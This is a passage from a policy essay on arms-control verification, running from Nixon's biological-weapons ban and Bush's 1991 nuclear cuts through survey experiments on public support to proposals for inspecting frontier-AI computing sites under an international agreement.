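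In public, Nixon talked more about the danger of biological weapons than about their usefulness. He briefed congressional leaders on 25 November and then told reporters that the weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969) did not make the decision depend on anything Moscow did. He kept chemical weapons for retaliation, promising only that the United States would not use them first.

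The secret order behind the announcement, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), permitted more than the speech suggested. Scientists could still study offensive germ warfare where planning defences required it, and the CIA was to keep monitoring other countries' programmes. The council's staff had already conceded that intelligence on the subject was "necessarily very limited".

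The decision shocked people who worked on the programme and pleased the activists who had campaigned against it, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). The Pentagon had argued that the country must match Soviet capabilities, and Time's *Banning the Germs* reported that Nixon had "rebuffed the generals' argument". A Democrat who overruled the generals in the middle of the Vietnam War might have had a harder time.

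### A convention with no inspectors

Nixon also endorsed a British draft treaty banning biological weapons, which until then only Canada had supported. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1969), he promised to seek "necessary safeguards" in the text. The Soviet Union had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but in March 1971 it offered a separate biological convention similar to the British draft. Neither draft provided for on-site inspection, but a country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations.

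Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, explained in his *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* why a complaints system would be adequate. Inspectors could not be effective, he wrote, unless they were "extraordinarily intrusive, to us as well as to the USSR", and the weapons were of doubtful use anyway. All the agencies therefore considered complaints "the only attainable system and hence adequate for these particular weapons". The standard of adequacy thus followed from what the negotiators could get. This was almost the reverse of the test ban talks, where the United States first decided how much checking it needed and then failed to get it.

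Kissinger also argued, more persuasively, that because the United States had already given up its biological weapons, it was better off if other countries promised to do the same, even if some of them lied. By joining the convention, the United States would give up almost nothing except the option of changing its mind, and American negotiators planned to propose a withdrawal clause to preserve even that option.

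Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it came into force on 26 March 1975, according to the U.S. State Department's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. Nixon sent it to the Senate in August 1972, but senators took more than two years to approve it. It was held up along with the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war and had stalled over whether it covered tear gas and herbicides. Soviet cheating had little to do with the delay. Nixon had hoped that renouncing biological weapons would help the Senate to ratify the protocol, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. The Senate approved both unanimously in December 1974, four months after Nixon resigned.

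### Bush's withdrawal of 1991

Bush had a more urgent reason to act. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, while thousands of tactical nuclear weapons were spread across a country that was breaking up. According to NTI, a nuclear security organisation, the coup convinced Bush that Soviet instability was a serious danger. A treaty would have taken years, and the Soviet government might not have lasted long enough to sign it.

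On 27 September Bush phoned Gorbachev to warn him, then announced the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives on television. The United States would destroy all its ground-launched tactical weapons, roughly 1,300 artillery shells and 850 warheads for short-range missiles. It would also take tactical weapons off surface ships and attack submarines, destroying some and storing the rest. It would keep the bombs that American aircraft carried in Europe. Bush asked Moscow to match these steps but ordered the cuts without waiting for an answer.

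Gorbachev replied on 5 October. He promised to destroy Soviet nuclear artillery shells, mines and short-range missile warheads, to remove tactical weapons from ships, and to stop nuclear tests for a year. The CIA's *Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces and Gorbachev's Nuclear Pledges* (1991) estimated that the cuts would eliminate almost 75 per cent of Soviet tactical warheads if Moscow made them. The agency doubted that Gorbachev could carry them out and expected the Soviets to ask for American help.

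Bush announced further cuts on 28 January 1992. Boris Yeltsin, president of the new Russian state, answered the next day by confirming Gorbachev's promises and pledging to destroy a third of Russia's naval tactical weapons and half of those for aircraft and air defence. By May the tactical warheads in the other former Soviet republics were back in Russia, which removed much of the danger that had worried Bush. The National Security Archive's *Unilateral U.S. Nuclear Pullback in 1991 Matched by Rapid Soviet Cuts* (2016) calls the combined effect of the two sides' cuts "real disarmament at lightning speed". Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2018) records that the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the fastest large cut in its history.

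Nobody outside Russia knows how much of its promised reduction Russia carried out. It never said how many tactical weapons it started with, and outside estimates for 1991 ran from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000. A 75 per cent cut would leave 3,000 warheads on the low estimate and 5,500 on the high one, so Russia could have 5,500 left whether it had made the full cut or cheated. In 2004 Stephen Rademaker, an American official, said that Russia had not fully kept its promises about ground-launched weapons. The Russian foreign ministry answered that the cuts had been a goodwill gesture, not an obligation. The weapons left after these unverified cuts account for part of the Russian advantage in tactical weapons that troubled critics of New START.

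### Reciprocal unilateral steps

Koch describes the initiatives as "unilateral-reciprocal", meaning that the United States acted on its own but challenged Moscow to follow. The psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed a similar method in 1962, and Kennedy's 1963 pledge on atmospheric tests had worked in much the same way. In outline:

1. The leader announces a limited step that leaves the country able to deter an attack.
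2. The leader says publicly what the rival should do in return.
3. The country begins with the part it can most easily undo, and watches what the rival does.
4. If the rival follows, the leader offers more. If not, the leader stops there or reverses the step.

The method is fast because it skips bargaining and ratification. Gorbachev took eight days to answer Bush, while negotiators had spent about nine years on START I. A president who acts alone also doesn't need votes from senators who want something in return. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* concludes that unilateral arms control turned out to be possible.

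Bush could have halted the cuts for some time after announcing them. American forces finished bringing the weapons back in mid-1992, but technicians did not take apart the last nuclear artillery shells until 2003. If Moscow had turned hostile in the first year, most of the shells would still have been intact. But that option, like any conditional promise, depended on monitoring. Bush had satellites, and he soon had access to a Russian government that wanted American money to dismantle its weapons, but he still could not count the warheads in a Russian storage bunker.

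The speed also meant that the two sides had no agreed text. Treaty negotiators have to define the weapons, exchange lists and agree on what counts as destroying one. Bush and Gorbachev did none of this, so Rademaker had no such text to cite when he complained 13 years later.

### What protected the two presidents

Both men had conservative credentials. Nixon was the anti-communist in the saying "only Nixon could go to China", and Bush had just won the Gulf War. But their records only partly explain why they could give up weapons without verification. The INF Treaty split conservatives even though Reagan signed it, whereas hardly anyone fought to keep biological weapons or nuclear artillery.

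The weapons' shortcomings probably mattered more. The Joint Staff had studied tactical nuclear weapons at the request of Colin Powell, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and recommended scrapping nuclear artillery as trouble-prone, expensive and largely obsolete. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, had wanted to get rid of ship-based nuclear cruise missiles since the mid-1980s. The Pentagon's policy staff, led by Paul Wolfowitz, strongly opposed the artillery recommendation, according to NTI. But opponents of the cuts would have had to explain why the army needed weapons that senior officers wanted to scrap.

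Nixon renounced biological weapons without the endorsement of the Joint Chiefs, the only body that did not support his choice, although Defense Secretary Laird, their civilian superior, had recommended it. This suggests that a president can act without the Chiefs' support when the weapon is unpopular and a much stronger deterrent remains. Kennedy needed their support for the test ban because it affected the nuclear arsenal itself.

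Both presidents also kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack. Nixon's scientists kept much of the knowledge they would need to restart the biological weapons programme, and the stockpile he destroyed would have decayed anyway.

### The Soviet programme and the missing blame

The Soviet Union, one of the convention's three official custodians, signed it and then secretly expanded its own work on germ weapons. David Hoffman's *Dead Hand* calls this "an audacious turn" (excerpt reposted by vipulmb, 2012). From the early 1970s a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat hid much of the programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement and assumed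 the Americans had hidden their programme too. Inspections might have corrected that mistake as well as exposing the Soviet cheating.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat. The Carter administration pressed the Soviets for an explanation in 1980, and Mauroni's collection of documents includes the embassy telegrams. Washington never used the convention's formal complaint procedure because complaints went to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto. Western governments learned the full extent of the programme only after another Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

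The convention failed about as badly as an arms agreement can, yet few people blamed Nixon, Gerald Ford (who ratified it) or the senators who had approved it. This was partly because of timing. Nixon had been out of office for 15 years when Pasechnik defected, and voters already blamed him for other things. The Soviet Union was also collapsing, so people saw the violation as a crime of the old regime. And since the Senate vote had been unanimous, neither party could use the failure against the other.

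I think Kissinger's point that the United States had nothing left to give up explains more. Nixon had abandoned biological weapons before Moscow promised anything, for reasons that held whether or not Moscow was honest. Without the convention, the Soviets would probably have built the same programme, and the Americans would still have had no biological weapons. Nixon also had not told the public that inspectors would catch cheating.

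 He was embarrassed by no broken guarantee, because he had never given one.

The Reagan administration cited Sverdlovsk when it accused Moscow of breaking its agreements. The case became a standard argument against trusting any treaty without inspections, and later negotiators had to answer for it even though they had not written the Biological Weapons Convention.

The blame model from the start assumed that a leader who missed the cheating would take 100 units of blame. The germ case suggests breaking that figure into parts:

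Blame for being fooled = 100 × chance the cheating surfaces while it can hurt the leader × share of the harm people trace to the leader's decision

With invented values of 0.2 and 0.1 for a case like Nixon's, the leader's expected blame is 2 units, even if the rival is certain to cheat and nothing catches it. That is less than the 3.6 units in the earlier example with good checks. The leader has excellent political cover even though the country has no assurance that the rival is complying.

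### Which protections would carry over to frontier AI

A leader who restrained the most advanced AI would lack the protection that helped Nixon and Bush most, because governments expect frontier AI to bring wealth and military power, and generals are unlikely to consider it a nuisance. If a rival cheated, its advantage might show within months, in better products or more capable cyberattacks, and critics would trace it directly to the decision to hold back. Putting 0.8 and 0.7 into the same formula gives 56 units of blame for being fooled. With a 30 per cent chance of cheating and no checks, expected blame is about 17 units, more than eight times the figure for biological weapons.

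Nuclear weapons would be a less useful fallback against an AI rival. They can deter a germ attack, but a threat to use them because a rival had pulled ahead in software or scientific research would not be believable. A country that paused new training would still have its existing models, which would give it some protection.

A laboratory that stopped training could resume quickly, because it would still have its chips and engineers, but it could not recover the lost time. A short pause with a fixed end date limits that loss and comes closest to what Bush did, provided the government can tell before the end date whether the rival has paused too.

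A hawkish record would still help, and so would endorsements from defence officials or the companies that build the models. Unverified restraint is also easier to defend when it covers uses of AI that military officers already distrust. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither offered inspections, and the agreement caused little controversy in Washington, since few American officers wanted to hand that decision to a machine.

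Nixon's argument about uncontrollable consequences seems to fit AI well, but it gives a leader less political cover than it did in 1969. Giving up germ weapons removed the risk of an American accident even if the Soviets kept theirs. A leader who paused AI development for fear that someone would build an uncontrollable system would give up the lead without removing the danger, because a rival that continued alone could still build one.

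## Survey experiments: whether verification moves public support

Nixon, Carter, Reagan and Obama had different reputations and struck different bargains with different rivals, so their cases cannot show how much inspections alone helped any of them. A survey experiment can change one thing at a time. Researchers randomly assign people to read slightly different descriptions of the same policy, so a large difference between the groups' answers probably comes from the wording.

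People often conflate three claims about verification. Polls give some evidence for the first, that people want it. The evidence for the second, that adding it to an agreement raises support, is thin. The third is that it reduces the blame a leader takes when a rival's cheating comes to light, and the closest evidence on that comes from experiments about something else. None of the experiments discussed here varied only the inspections in an agreement, though research on nuclear deals with Iran or North Korea may include one that did.

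### High support, with or without inspections

Americans favour arms control even when survey questions do not mention inspections. In most years since 2006, the University of Oklahoma has asked about 2,000 people how they feel about joining "a treaty that bans all nuclear test explosions". Peach reports in *What does the American public think about US nuclear weapons policy?* that average support is between 5 and 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. The question does not mention verification, although doubts about whether a ban could be verified were a main objection when the Senate rejected one in 1999.

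In autumn 2023 the polling company Ipsos asked 1,000 American adults about new nuclear treaties, again without mentioning checks. Eighty-eight per cent favoured negotiating one with China, and only 14 per cent opposed negotiating a replacement for New START with Russia (Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf, 2024, *Americans support arms control talks with Russia and China*). In early 2026, as New START expired, a YouGov poll found 91 per cent support for capping American and Russian arsenals, according to NTI's *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie?* NTI, which was campaigning for such caps, commissioned the poll with another group.

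The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gives people a briefing and the best arguments on each side before asking what they think. In February 2019 it asked about extending New START, a treaty it said "requires extensive inspections and information sharing". According to Voice of the People's *Nuclear Weapons*, 84 per cent found the argument for extending the treaty convincing, 44 per cent found the argument against convincing, and 82 per cent favoured extending it.

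Support was thus no higher when the question included inspections, but these surveys differ in too many other ways to show that inspections add nothing. Inspections also can't raise total support much when nearly nine people in ten already favour an agreement, though they might make that support firmer. Only 38 per cent of the Ipsos respondents "strongly" agreed with talks with China, and those who agreed less strongly are probably the ones a critic could win over.

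The evidence that people want verification is mostly indirect. In the Ipsos survey, the most common argument against talks was that the other side would cheat, chosen by 39 per cent for China and 29 per cent for Russia. Peace Research Center Prague's *New Report* (2024) extends the survey to 5,002 respondents in Britain, France, Germany and Poland. More than a third in every country thought the best argument against a deal was that China would probably cheat, yet almost 90 per cent approved of one. Americans felt much the same about the Soviet Union in 1980. Smetana and colleagues advise supporters of arms control to have arguments about effective verification ready. That seems sensible, but their survey did not test whether such arguments work.

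### Arguing about trust in Iran

Kwong (2024), in *Messaging and the Bomb*, came closer to a test. In January 2022, while diplomats were trying to revive the Iran deal, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans for their opinion of the deal before and after they read arguments for and against it. Each respondent was randomly assigned arguments about the deal's terms, American alliances, security or trust. The trust arguments dealt with Iran's honesty and with mechanisms for enforcing the deal, such as verification by the IAEA.

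Support fell by 7 points among people who read about trust, 8 among those who read about the deal's terms, 9 among those who read about security and 4 among those who read about alliances. The change within each group was statistically significant, but the differences between the groups were not. A debate that included verification reduced support for the deal about as much as the other debates did.

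Opponents of the deal reacted a little differently. In the trust group, 10 per cent of them switched to supporting it, compared with 4 to 6 per cent in the other groups. Kwong suggests that the deal's robust verification was a relatively strong argument. But the numbers are very small. Each group had about 250 people, so if a third opposed the deal at first, about eight switched in the trust group and three to five in each of the others.

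The design also could not isolate the effect of verification, because everyone who read an argument for trusting the deal's enforcement also read one against trusting it. This is realistic, since critics would challenge any president's description of an inspection system. But it does not show whether the deal would have lost more support if it had not included inspectors.

### When a friendly gesture fails

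Researchers have clearer results on how the leader's reputation matters. Mattes and Weeks (2018) describe an experiment from April and May 2017 with a representative sample of 1,200 Americans. Respondents read about a fictional President Richards, in office in 2027 during a tense dispute with China over the Arctic. Richards was described as either a hawk or a dove, and he either withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises or left things as they were.

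The gesture raised disapproval of a dovish Richards by 35 percentage points and of a hawkish one by 12. If the researchers divided the sample evenly, about 300 people saw each combination of reputation and policy, and the margin of error on the 23-point gap is roughly 11 points either way. The hawk's advantage is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, note that earlier evidence was mixed but reach the same conclusion from a series of experiments.

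The researchers then told people how China had responded and asked for their opinion of Richards again. When China took advantage of the gesture, respondents punished both the hawk and the dove, but the dove significantly more. When China responded in a friendly way, the hawk was more popular than if he had done nothing, but the dove was still less popular.

That last result is hard to reconcile with the blame model used so far, which assumes that a leader suffers no blame if the rival complies. If a dove loses approval even when the gesture works, inspections that only make cheating less likely cannot remove the whole penalty. They would also have to persuade voters that the policy was wise, which is one of the two things Mattes and Weeks think a hawk's reputation does.

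Richards acted alone, with no agreement and no inspectors, so his scenario resembles Bush's withdrawal of tactical weapons more than a treaty. That may be why respondents disliked a conciliatory step even though most Americans tell pollsters they favour negotiated limits. But voters may also judge a policy and a president by different standards. Friedman (2022), in *Issue-Image Tradeoffs and the Politics of Foreign Policy*, argues from a preregistered experiment that hawkish positions make leaders look strong, which gives leaders a reason to be more hawkish than voters want. If so, a president could sign an agreement that most people like and still look weak.

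Two American experiments in 2021 tested how people respond when a rival makes the first concession. In one, 2,389 people read that Russia had nine Arctic bases to America's seven. When Russia closed one base, 18 per cent wanted the United States to reduce its own, compared with 44 per cent when Russia closed seven. The Russian leader's reputation mattered much less. People were 31 percentage points more likely to believe that a dovish leader wanted peace, but when Russia closed only one base, a dovish reputation raised support for an American cut by less than 3 points. Respondents seem to have cared more about whether their country would end up weaker than about whether the rival was sincere. If voters think the same way about AI, proof that China is keeping its word may do little to increase support for an agreement that they believe would keep China ahead.

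In the 2019 Maryland survey, accusations of cheating did not turn most people against the INF Treaty. Respondents were told that Washington and Moscow had accused each other of breaking the treaty and that both denied it. About 65 per cent found the argument for leaving convincing, yet 66 per cent, including 55 per cent of Republicans, chose to stay and keep negotiating, according to Voice of the People. Respondents were not asked whom they blamed.

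### Who delivers the message

Presidents also rely on other people to vouch for an agreement. Guisinger and Saunders (2016), in *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues*, found that how much this helps depends on the issue. On some international issues, any message could shift opinion, even one from an unnamed expert or an expert on the other side, while on others only messages with a party label mattered. A clean report from an inspectorate would probably help a leader on the first kind of issue, but it may persuade hardly anyone once an agreement has become a party matter, as the Iran deal did.

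In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons tested the US government's case against the treaty banning nuclear weapons on 1,219 Americans. Criticism on security and institutional grounds raised opposition to the treaty the most, but had little effect on people's dislike of nuclear weapons. Critics can therefore weaken support for an agreement by attacking its terms, without having to defend an arms race.

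Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf's theory is that public opinion on arms control moves easily because the subject is so technical that most people know little about it and judge treaties by simple rules of thumb, which politicians and experts can appeal to (Peace Research Center Prague, *New article on public support for arms control*). *Public support for arms control in the third nuclear age* (2025; in print March 2026) tested this with a survey in five NATO countries, followed by an experiment on elite messages in the United States and Britain. The theory implies that the slogan "inspectors will be there" might sway people who know nothing about the inspections, and that "they'll hide it anyway" might sway them just as well.

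### Polls on AI and China

The largest relevant experiment on AI is Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. It used a conjoint design, in which respondents choose between two proposals whose features all vary at random, which lets researchers estimate how much each feature matters. The proposals favoured either safety or innovation, put either governments or companies in charge, and applied either nationally or internationally.

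Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that favoured safety. Government control and international rules each made a difference of only about 3 points. Support for international rules was weaker in the two countries that matter most to an AI agreement. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. The Chinese preference for safety was not statistically significant. The study varied only these three features and did not test verification or a rival's compliance.

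Three American polls come closer to asking about restraint toward a rival:

| Poll | What people considered | Who accepts limits | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) | Stricter AI rules at the risk of losing America's lead | United States | None mentioned |
| ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) | An AI agreement that Trump would negotiate with China | China | None mentioned |
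| Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) | A treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons | All parties | International enforcement agency |

In April 2026 a majority of voters surveyed by Change Research preferred stricter AI rules, even if that meant "potentially losing America's lead in AI development". The choice did not depend on China doing anything in return. But people who favor stricter rules in general may feel differently about a particular limit once a rival has ignored it, so the poll is only tentative evidence that a president could restrain American AI without a reciprocal promise.

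ARI, an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, commissioned a poll of 750 Republican voters in May 2026. The question said that Trump could force the Chinese "to agree to American rules on artificial intelligence", and that these rules would keep terrorists from using AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, and let America set the global standard. Seventy-seven per cent said they would support Trump negotiating such an agreement and 9 per cent said they would oppose it, with a margin of error of 4 points. But the question described China accepting American terms, and it named a president whom most of these voters presumably liked, so the poll is weak evidence of how they would react to limits on American companies.

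The same poll has the clearest evidence that people want AI checked. About 85 per cent supported independent audits "to verify their systems are secure", but those systems belonged to AI companies, not to a foreign government.

The Program for Public Consultation asked 1,202 adults in summer 2025 about a treaty against weapons that use AI to fire on targets without human control. Between 60 and 64 per cent found each argument against it convincing, including the argument that American restraint could give enemies the upper hand. Yet 74 per cent favoured the treaty and an agency to enforce it, so at least a third of the sample must therefore have supported the treaty despite finding an argument against it convincing. It is unclear whether the agency increased support, because the survey asked everyone about the treaty and the agency together.

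None of these polls asked one group a question that included verification or reciprocity and another group the same question without it. Comparing results across the polls cannot show the effect of either condition, because the three questions describe quite different policies.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

Researchers could test the claims about support and blame with one survey about an AI agreement with China. It might run as follows:

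1. Everyone reads about a fictional president who agrees to limit the training of powerful AI models. Chance decides whether the president is a hawk or a dove, and whether the limit is unilateral, reciprocal or conditional on China's compliance.
2. Chance also decides whether the agreement has no checks, relies on American intelligence or lets inspectors into computing sites.
3. Half the respondents read a critic's claim that China could evade the checks.
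4. Everyone says whether they support the agreement, whether they approve of the president and how likely they think it is that cheating would come to light.
5. Respondents then learn that China complied, that the United States caught it cheating early, or that its cheating surfaced only after it had pulled ahead. They rate the president again.

The answers in the fourth step would show whether inspections raise support and whether that effect survives criticism. For blame, the important comparison is between people who read that cheating was discovered late under an agreement with inspectors and people who read the same about an agreement without them. Inspections might increase the blame, because a president who promised that inspectors would catch cheating would have to explain why they failed, which Nixon never had to do. The results could also replace the blame model's invented numbers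 with measured ones.

If about half of people approve of the president, researchers need about 1,600 respondents for each version of the survey to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two versions. Testing whether inspections help a dove 5 points more than a hawk would take about 12,500 people in total, ten times as many as in the experiment about President Richards.

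### Voters and legislators

Even a well-designed survey makes verification look simpler than it is. Respondents who read that inspectors will visit computing sites have little reason to doubt it. In a real debate they would hear months of the sort of dispute over monitoring that hurt Carter in 1979, while an experiment usually records what people think a few minutes after reading a paragraph.

Most voters would not follow the debate closely. In a survey by Smetana and colleagues, only 15 per cent of Americans knew what New START dealt with, and about half had never heard of it. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, argues that low knowledge and interest help explain why the public and national security professionals think differently about nuclear weapons. Senators, by contrast, have staff, classified briefings and party leaders to answer to, and Kreps and colleagues showed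 that they can ask for something in return for an endorsement. On AI, too, Lundgren and Tallberg found that well-paid, highly educated managers and professionals put less weight on safety than other people did.

Policymakers pay some attention to public opinion. In an experiment reported in *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog 2025), British parliamentarians and American and British officials were more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a non-nuclear enemy when they read that public support for it was high. But public support has not been enough to save arms agreements. The Senate rejected the test ban, Trump left the INF Treaty and New START expired, all against the wishes of large public majorities.

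A lack of public support may hurt an agreement more than having it helps. Kwong points to the 1994 Agreed Framework, which aimed to stop North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. The Clinton administration struggled to build support for it, which emboldened Republicans in Congress to withhold money the deal needed, and the deal eventually collapsed.

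## Monitoring large computing sites: what a leader could show sceptics

A president would have to tell the Senate what inspectors at computing sites were looking for, a detail that survey questions can leave out. Most proposals focus on compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. Developers make a model by running data through algorithms on thousands of specialised chips. The chips are physical, expensive and scarce, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

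An agreement would probably set a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which developers must declare a training run, open it to checks or abandon it. Computation is measured in operations, which are single steps of arithmetic, and the totals are so large that engineers write them as powers of ten.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task), has drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any site with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be monitored.

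Other proposals set different thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, and the four that set a threshold would ban runs starting anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold range. Scher and his co-authors admit that nobody knows how large a run must be to become dangerous, so negotiators would have to settle the threshold politically, as they tried to do with the number of inspections in the test ban talks.

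### What inspectors would check

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe checks that would work together roughly like this:

1. Each government declares where its AI chips are, how many there are and who owns them. A registry records every later sale or move. Fewer than 20 factories make the leading chips, so inspectors can follow new ones from the start.
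2. Inspectors visit the declared data centres, count chips and compare their identification numbers with the registry. Cameras and checks at the gates then show whether any chips leave.
3. Each government uses its own satellites and intelligence to look for undeclared sites. Construction work, cooling equipment and large power supplies can all give a data centre away.
4. Operators keep records of what their chips were doing and for how long.
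5. Inspectors re-run part of the declared work to see whether they get the same result. They then add up the chip time they have confirmed and work out whether the remainder could conceal a forbidden run.

Inspectors could check a random sample of chip locations instead of counting every chip. If 300 of a site's 30,000 chips were missing, checking 300 randomly chosen locations would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one gap.

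Re-running the work is much harder, because it requires a company's code and model, which may be among a country's most valuable secrets. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues suggest a neutral data centre that both governments build and guard. While the original work is running, the operator hands over a cryptographic commitment, a short string computed from the data that doesn't reveal it. Later the operator sends the data to the centre, which uses the string to confirm that the data is unchanged. The centre's computers then test the data against the rules and report only the result.

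Researchers are still developing the components of such a monitoring system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect raw evidence from the data entering and leaving a group of chips. Inspectors could then compare that evidence with the declared work. The paper doesn't address undeclared chips.

Scher and Thiergart also propose a check that requires no access to code. Operators would divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with only slow connections between groups. These would be fast enough for a finished model to answer users' questions in text, but too slow for the groups to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors could confirm this by examining the network equipment and watching it with cameras.

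### Four verdicts on readiness

Scher and Thiergart estimate that a registry, chip counts and satellite searches could each be ready within a year. Most of the other methods they list need years of research. They still think countries could verify many agreements soon, because inspectors with enough physical access can often do what better technology might do later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) agrees that inspections are possible now, but warns that they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

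Harack and colleagues are more cautious, judging that governments could not verify rules on data centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that algorithms will improve rapidly and that treaties will cover even the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies.

Scher, Abecassis and their co-authors believe their draft treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though they concede that the political will is missing. Their conclusion differs from the Oxford verdict largely because the two systems would place different demands on the host. Harack and colleagues want checks that protect each side's secrets, whereas the draft treaty would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips and require operators to switch off hardware whose use nobody could verify. A president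 could start the treaty's system sooner, but would have more trouble persuading generals and technology companies to accept it.

Koopmanschap and Barten break the problem into three tasks: policing sites already monitored, bringing new chips into the system, and finding hidden sites. They think the first two remain manageable even if dangerous models come to need much less computing. Finding hidden sites becomes impractical soonest, because small data centres are harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

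Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but whose catalogue of large data centres accounted for only 15 per cent of the chips. They also cite another researcher's test, in which a program that examined satellite images found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100s, but missed the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but Koopmanschap and Barten accept that even much larger sites might escape notice if a government worked hard to hide them.

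### A worked example

Of the four proposals with thresholds, two would ban a training run of 10^26 operations and two would require a licence for it. An H100 might deliver roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 2.9 million days, and 30,000 chips would take about 96 days.

A legislator could understand much of this without knowing how AI works. Thirty thousand chips fill a large building, which inspectors can visit and satellites can photograph. The chips would draw about 30 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 25,000 American homes. Because the run takes three months, inspectors visiting monthly would have three chances to notice it before it finished.

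Showing what the chips are doing is harder. Suppose inspectors match 95 per cent of the site's chip time over those 96 days to permitted work. In the other 5 per cent, the chips could have performed at most 5 × 10^24 operations, far too few for the run in the example, so the president can say that the run did not happen there.

Under the draft treaty's ban at 10^24, the same records would not be enough to show that the site had complied, because the unexplained chip time would be enough for five forbidden runs. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99 per cent of the chip time. They would also get less warning, since 30,000 chips could complete a run of that size in about a day. The president would therefore have a weaker claim to have verified the low limit, even though it sounds tougher to a sceptic. The low limit does help with small groups of chips, because 16 chips at the same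 speed would need about five years to reach it.

### Good evidence and persuasive evidence

The easiest evidence to explain to a legislator is not the best evidence of compliance.

| Evidence | What it can show | Readiness | Use in a political debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and chip counts | Declared chips are in the right place | Within about a year | A number that people can understand |
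| Satellite and power evidence | Large sites exist, declared or not | Available for large sites | A photograph or a meter reading |
| Usage records | How operators say they used the chips | Needs agreed rules and secure records | An expert has to explain them |
| Re-running declared work | Whether the records are accurate | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Most people must take an expert's word |

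Nobody has tested the last column on legislators, but the SALT II argument over missile photographs suggests that sceptics could easily rebut simple evidence. They could reply that a picture of a data centre cannot show which model is being trained inside. A leader who relied on the stronger evidence would need endorsers with technical knowledge, as Carter needed John Glenn.

The political and technical value of verification can also diverge after the agreement starts. A president could truthfully announce that inspectors had found every declared chip while knowing little about undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips, more than 30 times the number in the example, might remain unaccounted for after further tracing. A critic could cite that total without mentioning that the chips are probably scattered among many owners.

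### Counting chips and counting missiles

Inspectors under the INF Treaty recorded 7,681 items, and everyone understood that no missiles could remain. There are more than 2,600 times as many frontier AI chips, and governments want to keep most of them working. Unlike a missile count, which measured the threat directly, a chip count measures only what a country could do.

Chips are easier to monitor in one respect, because so few companies can produce them. Three firms make the high-speed memory they need, and only one, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Monitoring these suppliers could track new chips much as inspectors at the Votkinsk factory tracked new missiles. But as at Votkinsk, it would not account for items that had left the factory before monitoring began.

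The larger difference is that AI is dual-use, with both civilian and military purposes. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compared 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders could distinguish their military uses from civilian ones and how widely armies and businesses used them. Long-range missiles were easy to identify and had few other uses, so inspectors could check them without learning much else. AI's military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones, and it is useful almost everywhere. Vaynman and Volpe therefore put it in a "dead zone", where arms control has almost always failed.

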